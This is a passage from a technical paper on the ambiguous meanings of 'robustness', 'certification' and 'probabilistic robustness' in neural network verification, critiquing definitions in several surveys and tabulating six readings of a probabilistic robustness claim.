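Control engineers had the same problem with the word "confidence". Barmish, Lagoa and Tempo called the curve of P(ρ) against the radius the "confidence degradation function". Chen and colleagues renamed it the "robustness function" because they also needed a "confidence band" to show the sampling error in their estimate of the curve. Otherwise, "confidence" would have referred to both the curve and the uncertainty about it.

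### Words from several fields

Brau and colleagues remark that research communities sometimes use the terms robustness, certification and verification inconsistently. In their tutorial, a verifier checks a radius that the user supplies, while certification means finding a radius at which the label is constant. Li and colleagues instead say a verifier provides certification whenever it confirms the radius it was given.

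Security researchers look for the worst perturbation, whereas reliability engineers work with failure rates. DIN SPEC 92001-2 similarly treats adversarial robustness as a matter of security and corruption robustness as a matter of safety. Zhao likewise connects worst-case robustness with security and probabilistic robustness with safety.

Many authors do not follow this division. Wang, Ai and colleagues point out that some papers use "maximum safety radius" for the largest radius without adversarial examples, although this is a worst-case measure. "Probabilistic safety" for Bayesian neural networks also requires a safe output at every input in a set, so only the weights are random.

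International standards do not settle what the term means. The draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 25059 treats robustness as part of reliability, while the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24028 does the reverse. The draft standard defines robustness as the "degree" to which an AI system maintains its performance "under any circumstances", where older definitions used "ability". "Degree" suggests a number between 0% and 100%, but "any circumstances" seems to allow no exceptions, so both a failure share and a worst-case proof could arguably fit the definition.

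### Is the 2023 survey ambiguous?

Mu and Lim call "probabilistic robustness" ambiguous in deterministic contexts and cite as their example the survey by Li and colleagues, which appeared at a security conference in 2023.

The survey's definition does not support the charge. Li and colleagues specify that "the randomness is independent of the input", so the probability comes from the verifier's own random draws, not from the pair or from what someone knows about an unfinished verification. The phrase "probabilistic robustness verification" is unfortunate, but they use it for randomised smoothing, not for deterministic certificates.

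The complaint is more convincing for certified accuracy. Li and colleagues define this as the fraction of test samples that a verifier certifies, without mentioning the distribution behind the test set. Brau and colleagues explicitly write the corresponding quantity as a probability over pairs from D.

A leaderboard in the survey shows how easy it is to overlook the random pair. For CIFAR-10 with ℓ1 radius 1.0, the two best methods have certified accuracies of 63.07% and 63%. Only the second figure has an asterisk, which marks probabilistic verification, because the first comes from a deterministic form of smoothing and has no α. But both figures are averages over test images, and the leaderboard doesn't mark this source of uncertainty. If each came from 500 images, its 95% interval would extend about four percentage points in either direction, so a difference of 0.07 points would not be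 meaningful.

Mu and Lim are therefore right that a deterministic certificate leads to a probabilistic statement once someone averages over pairs. The survey leaves this probability unstated, but that omission does not make its definition of probabilistic verification ambiguous.

The paper's own two-way distinction leaves out randomness in the verifier's samples and in the perturbation. The paper introduces the distinction for deterministic certificates, where neither is random, and covers both elsewhere through α and κ. The distinction is misleading only if read as a list of everything that "probabilistic robustness" can mean.

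Mu and Lim's notation also hides a random quantity. They say that a pair satisfies "probabilistic robust accuracy" if

P(P(h(x′) ≠ y) > κ) ≤ α.

For a given pair, the inner probability is a fixed number that either exceeds κ or doesn't, so the outer probability can only be 0 or 1, and α has no effect. The formula makes sense only if the outer probability refers to the random draws of Mu and Lim's test, which do not appear in the formula. Mu and Lim explain the condition as a limit on the probability that the failure share is too high, but their test limits how often a pair passes when its failure share is too high. Li, Zhang and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of statement as posterior probabilities and frequentist guarantees, respectively.

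### Questions that identify the sense

A reader can usually work out which probability a paper means by asking:

- What is drawn at random?
- What stays fixed?
- What event does the probability refer to?
- Who or what picks the perturbation?

There is also a middle case between attackers and accidents, in which an opponent chooses the noise distribution from a large class and chance then picks the perturbation. Berrada and colleagues tested this case on a network trained on digits, which they wanted to be less confident about letters than about digits. They measured success by a lower bound on the probability that the network is more confident about a random digit than about a random noisy letter. The bound was 5.4% when the opponent could choose any noise within the size limit, and 23.2% when their method also used what they knew about the noise distribution.

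Consider the sentence "the network is robust with probability 99.9%". The questions lead to at least six readings:

| Drawn at random | Held fixed | Event with probability 99.9% | Who picks the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pair | The network | The network is robust at the pair | An attacker |
| Nothing; the probability is a degree of belief | The pair and the partial results | The network is robust at this pair | An attacker |
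| The verifier's samples | A pair at which the network is not robust | The verifier refuses to certify it | An attacker |
| The perturbation | The network and the input | The network gives the correct label | Chance |
| The weights | The perturbation ball | The resulting network is correct throughout the ball | An attacker who knows the weights |
| The weights | The perturbation ball | The resulting network is correct at the chosen point | An attacker who does not know the weights |

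In the running example, the first reading is false because the network is robust at no more than 65% of the test pairs. The second is unjustified for undecided pair 731, where the probability estimated from the sample of similar pairs was about 84%. The fourth is true at that pair if the network labels 99.99% of perturbations correctly, as in the calculation of tower robustness, but false at a pair where the attack succeeded and the network labels only 99% of perturbations correctly.

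We learn almost nothing about the network from the third reading, because a verifier with α = 0.001 meets this condition even if the network is not robust at any pair. The last two readings don't apply to the running example, because its weights are fixed. For the 1,000 Bayesian networks described above, the fifth reading is false and the sixth is true.
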